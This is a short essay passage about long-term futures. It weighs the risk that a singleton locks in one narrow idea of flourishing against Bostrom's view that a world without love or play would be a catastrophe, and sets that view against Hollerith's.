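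A singleton could also do great harm by using the power that protected friendship to enforce somebody's narrow idea of flourishing on everyone for a very long time, with no rival left to show that another way of life was better. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how probable the joyless future is, and Bostrom establishes only that it is possible. But he and the advocates of stripping describe similar outcomes, though he regards a world without love or play as a catastrophe, even if its machines last for ever, and Hollerith would regard it as free of contaminants.
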